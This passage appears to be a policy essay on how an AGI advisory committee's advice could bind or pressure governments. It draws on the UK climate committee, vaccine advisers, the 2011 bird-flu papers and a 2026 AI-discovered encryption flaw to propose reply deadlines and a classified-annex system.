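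A duty to follow or explain works best when the advice concerns a single number. For each five-year period, the UK Parliament sets a carbon budget, a limit on the country's emissions. Section 9 of the Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to take the Climate Change Committee's advice into account before they propose a budget, and to publish their reasons if they choose a different level. In an AI law, the number could be a capability threshold. If the AI committee recommended a threshold of 8 hours and the minister chose 16, the minister would have to publish the reason with the draft regulations, in time for legislators to question it.

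### Advice that ministers must carry out

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises British health ministers on vaccines. Regulations made in 2009 require the Health Secretary to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that certain JCVI recommendations are carried out in England. The duty applies only if the Health Secretary asked for the advice, the recommendation concerns a national vaccination programme, and the committee has shown that it would be cost-effective. It doesn't cover vaccines for travel or particular jobs.

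These limits leave the government with considerable control. In March 2014 the JCVI recommended vaccinating babies against meningitis B if the government could buy the vaccine at a cost-effective price. Ministers and the manufacturer took a year to agree on a price, and vaccination began in September 2015. The advice put pressure on both sides to reach a deal, but it didn't oblige the health service to pay whatever the company asked.

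The duty also didn't stop ministers from introducing a vaccination programme that failed the JCVI's test, although the JCVI could require one that met it. In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because the benefit to their health was only slightly greater than the known risks. It suggested that the government seek advice on wider effects, including on schooling. The UK's four chief medical officers considered these effects and supported offering a first dose, and ministers went ahead.

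Binding advice would suit an AGI committee only on narrow questions. For example, a law could require the regulator to order another test whenever the committee asked for one, up to a yearly limit on cost. Binding advice on whether to release a model, unlike a request for a test, would settle how much risk the public should accept, and unelected members shouldn't make that choice.

Giving a committee binding powers would make its seats more valuable to anyone who wanted to control its decisions. Most American health insurers have to cover vaccines that the federal vaccine committee, ACIP, recommends and the CDC adopts. As health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could therefore affect insurance coverage as well as advice by replacing ACIP's members. Members of a committee with binding powers need stronger protection from dismissal than members of one whose advice a minister can reject.

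### What the duty to reply has achieved

The Climate Change Committee has been much more successful with its carbon budgets than with its other advice. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, examined its main statutory recommendations up to 2016. Fankhauser had previously been a member of the committee.

| Recommendation | Parliament's decision | Followed |
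|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions by at least 80% by 2050 (2008) | Adopted | Fully |
| First three carbon budgets (2009) | Adopted | Fully |
| Fourth budget, and tighter earlier ones (2011) | Adopted the fourth, subject to a review; left the others alone | Partly |
| Keep the fourth budget unchanged (2014) | Kept it | Fully |
| Fifth budget, including international shipping (2016) | Adopted the figure, left out shipping | Partly |

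The fourth budget survived opposition from the Treasury. But ministers quietly dropped the advice to tighten the earlier budgets, and the government later wanted to use the resulting slack to make up for missed cuts. A duty to explain why they chose a different number is less useful when ministers accept the committee's number but drop a recommendation that came with it.

Ministers eventually followed the committee's advice on shipping. By June 2026 they had laid an order to count the country's share of emissions from international shipping and aviation from the sixth carbon budget onwards, a decade after Parliament left shipping out of the fifth.

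Advice on specific policies has done much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, classified the government's replies to 592 recommendations made in annual progress reports between 2009 and 2020. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, gives the breakdown:

| Subject | Replies | Rejected | Non-committal | Accepted |
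|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 484 | 47% | 31% | About 22% |
| Adapting to climate change | 108 | 49% | 24% | About 27% |

Overall, the government accepted 23% of recommendations, or about 136, but only 2% of those, or about three, in full. Dudley and colleagues measured written acceptance, so ministers may have accepted some advice and never acted on it, or rejected some and adopted it later.

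The gap between carbon budgets and other advice doesn't prove that a duty to explain works better than a duty to reply. Governments would probably find carbon budgets easier to accept under any procedure, because a budget is one prominent figure for a period up to 12 years away, while a progress report may recommend that current ministers spend money on home insulation. Still, the replies to progress reports show how little a duty to reply can achieve on its own. Averchenkova and colleagues found that these replies often merely promised to "explore" a proposal or consult on it.

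An AGI law should specify what counts as a reply. It could require the minister to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, and to give a date for any action. A recommendation still "under consideration" after 60 days would count as rejected, and the minister would then have to give the legislature reasons.

### How to word a recommendation

Repeated advice on adaptation was nearly five times as likely to be accepted as new advice. Advice on emissions was more than four times as likely to be accepted if it covered several sectors rather than one. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports that accepted recommendations were more likely to be short and clear, with one addressee and one action.

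Recommendations on emissions with a numerical target or a delivery date were accepted less often. This is only an association, but the reason is probably that ministers can see what they would be promising. If an AGI committee left out the numbers in response, it would get more agreement but less action. A recommendation that the regulator cut the incident reporting deadline from 15 days to three by 1 March is harder to accept than one to strengthen incident reporting, but anyone can check on 2 March whether it has happened. The committee should keep the date and repeat the advice if the regulator refuses.

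### Who uses the reports

The Climate Change Committee's reports have had more influence through Parliament than through ministers' replies. Averchenkova and colleagues counted 856 mentions of the committee in parliamentary proceedings between December 2008 and May 2018. From 2010 to 2017, members mentioned it almost five times as often as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Labour, in opposition for most of the period, accounted for about 60% of the mentions in the House of Commons, and no prime minister had mentioned the committee.

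When a government must reply to a trusted report, its opponents can cite the report, ask why a minister rejected a particular recommendation, and quote the reply. An AGI committee could help them by listing every overdue reply and rejected recommendation on a single page.

Courts can add pressure only where a statute imposes a duty. Campaign groups won High Court cases in July 2022 and May 2024 against UK government climate plans that didn't meet the requirements of the Climate Change Act. They couldn't have won just by showing that ministers had ignored the Climate Change Committee's advice on heat pumps, because the act doesn't oblige ministers to follow it.

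### The challenge to the Climate Change Act

A parliament can repeal any of these duties. The House of Commons gave the climate bill its final approval in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), which covers 2008 to 2018, found that most politicians supported the climate committee, and found little evidence that they had politicised its analysis.

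That agreement has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, which would remove both the targets and the committee's legal basis. Reform UK had already promised to abandon the net zero target. Asked about the committee's latest report in July 2025, a Labour minister used it to attack both parties as "stuck in the past", according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change Committee Report* (2025).

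The climate committee was still reporting under the act in June 2026, and the government had proposed a seventh carbon budget at the level it advised. But the committee's position now depends on who wins the next election. An AGI committee could face the same problem sooner if voters came to see its advice as one party's policy. It can reduce that risk by briefing the opposition as fully as the government, and by reporting when a danger turns out to be smaller than its members expected. Some risk would remain, because the climate committee's critics object to the goal Parliament gave it, and better reports won't settle that disagreement.

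### Bird flu: a board that changed its mind

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers.

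In December 2011 the government announced the advice of the board, which had no power over the journals. The board recommended publishing the main conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted scientists and health officials who needed those details to receive them privately, but no system existed for choosing those people or sending them the papers. Export rules and other legal problems made it hard to build one quickly. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them.

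The teams revised their papers and supplied more information. Fouchier's team made clear, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board was right to reconsider when the evidence changed, and the public could see from the split vote how hard the second decision had been. But it was wrong to recommend private sharing before anyone had worked out how to do it. Michael Osterholm, a member, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. An AGI committee should choose its own witnesses when it reviews a decision to keep something secret.

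### Encryption: secrecy without a committee

Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the newer post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses and that the public faced no immediate threat.

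Withholding the methods was sensible, since attackers could have used them before banks and hospitals replaced the vulnerable systems. The public warnings were handled less well. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true, but readers had to work out how. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

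An AGI committee could have issued one urgent report giving the likely time before an attack, the kinds of system to replace first, and its confidence in both. The joint statement's advice was to move to the new standards faster, but a hospital that could afford to replace only a third of its systems this year could not tell from it which to replace first. Officials may have told some operators privately. A committee whose members had security clearance could have checked whether the right operators had been told.

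It could also have judged how long secrecy was likely to last. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so others may do the same. If four more laboratories each had a 5% chance a month of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one would find it within six months would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and anyone slower would be relying on secrecy after it had probably failed.

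Unlike bird flu, the encryption problem has a known remedy. Once most important systems have moved to the new standards, the methods will be much less dangerous to publish, so a committee could tie publication to the progress of that move. The flu papers had no comparable point at which they would become safer to publish, because people's lungs can't be replaced the way encryption can.

### A public report with a classified annex

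The committee should write the public report first, with all its conclusions and recommendations, and move a detail to the annex only if publishing it would help an attacker, expose an intelligence source or reveal a genuine trade secret. Embarrassment to a minister or a developer would not justify moving it. Even a recommendation can reveal the danger, as "replace this algorithm by June" might. The public version could then state that the committee had made a confidential recommendation, and to whom.

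Someone outside the committee has to check its reports for secrets, and that power is easy to abuse. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. The prime minister can remove material that would harm the intelligence agencies' work, but the published report must state that something is missing. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia. He didn't clear it until after the December election. The new parliament then took months to form a new committee, which published the report in July 2020.

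An AGI law could give officials ten working days to object to specific passages of a regular report, and one day for an urgent report. If they missed the deadline, the committee could publish the report. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, a judge with a security clearance would decide, and the committee would publish the rest of the report in the meantime.

The annex needs a list of readers, because a secret that nobody outside the government can read offers no check on the government:

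| Reader | Access to the annex |
|---|---|
| Cleared committee members and a few staff | All of it |
| The responsible minister and the officials who will decide | All of it, except the identities of whistleblowers |
| A small group of legislators from several parties | The evidence behind each recommendation, and the government's reply |
| The developer | Findings about its own model, without intelligence or whistleblowers' identities |
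| Operators of systems at risk | What they need to protect those systems |
| Other committee members | Whether the annex changes the advice, and in which direction |

Before it has anything to withhold, the committee should agree on these arrangements, including how a hospital or a foreign government would receive the part meant for it. The NSABB's experience shows how hard that is to organise afterwards. The secretariat should log everyone who opens the annex, which would help to trace a leak and show whether the minister had opened it.

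The government should reply to a confidential recommendation by the same deadline as a public one. The reply would go to the legislators on the list, who could question the minister in private and tell the rest of the legislature whether a reply had arrived. Without these rules, a minister could avoid an awkward reply by having the recommendation classified.

Every passage in the annex should carry an expiry date, at most six months away. On that date the committee would publish the passage unless it found that the original danger remained. For the encryption flaws, it would check how many critical systems still used the vulnerable algorithms. If almost none did, it could include the methods in the next public report.
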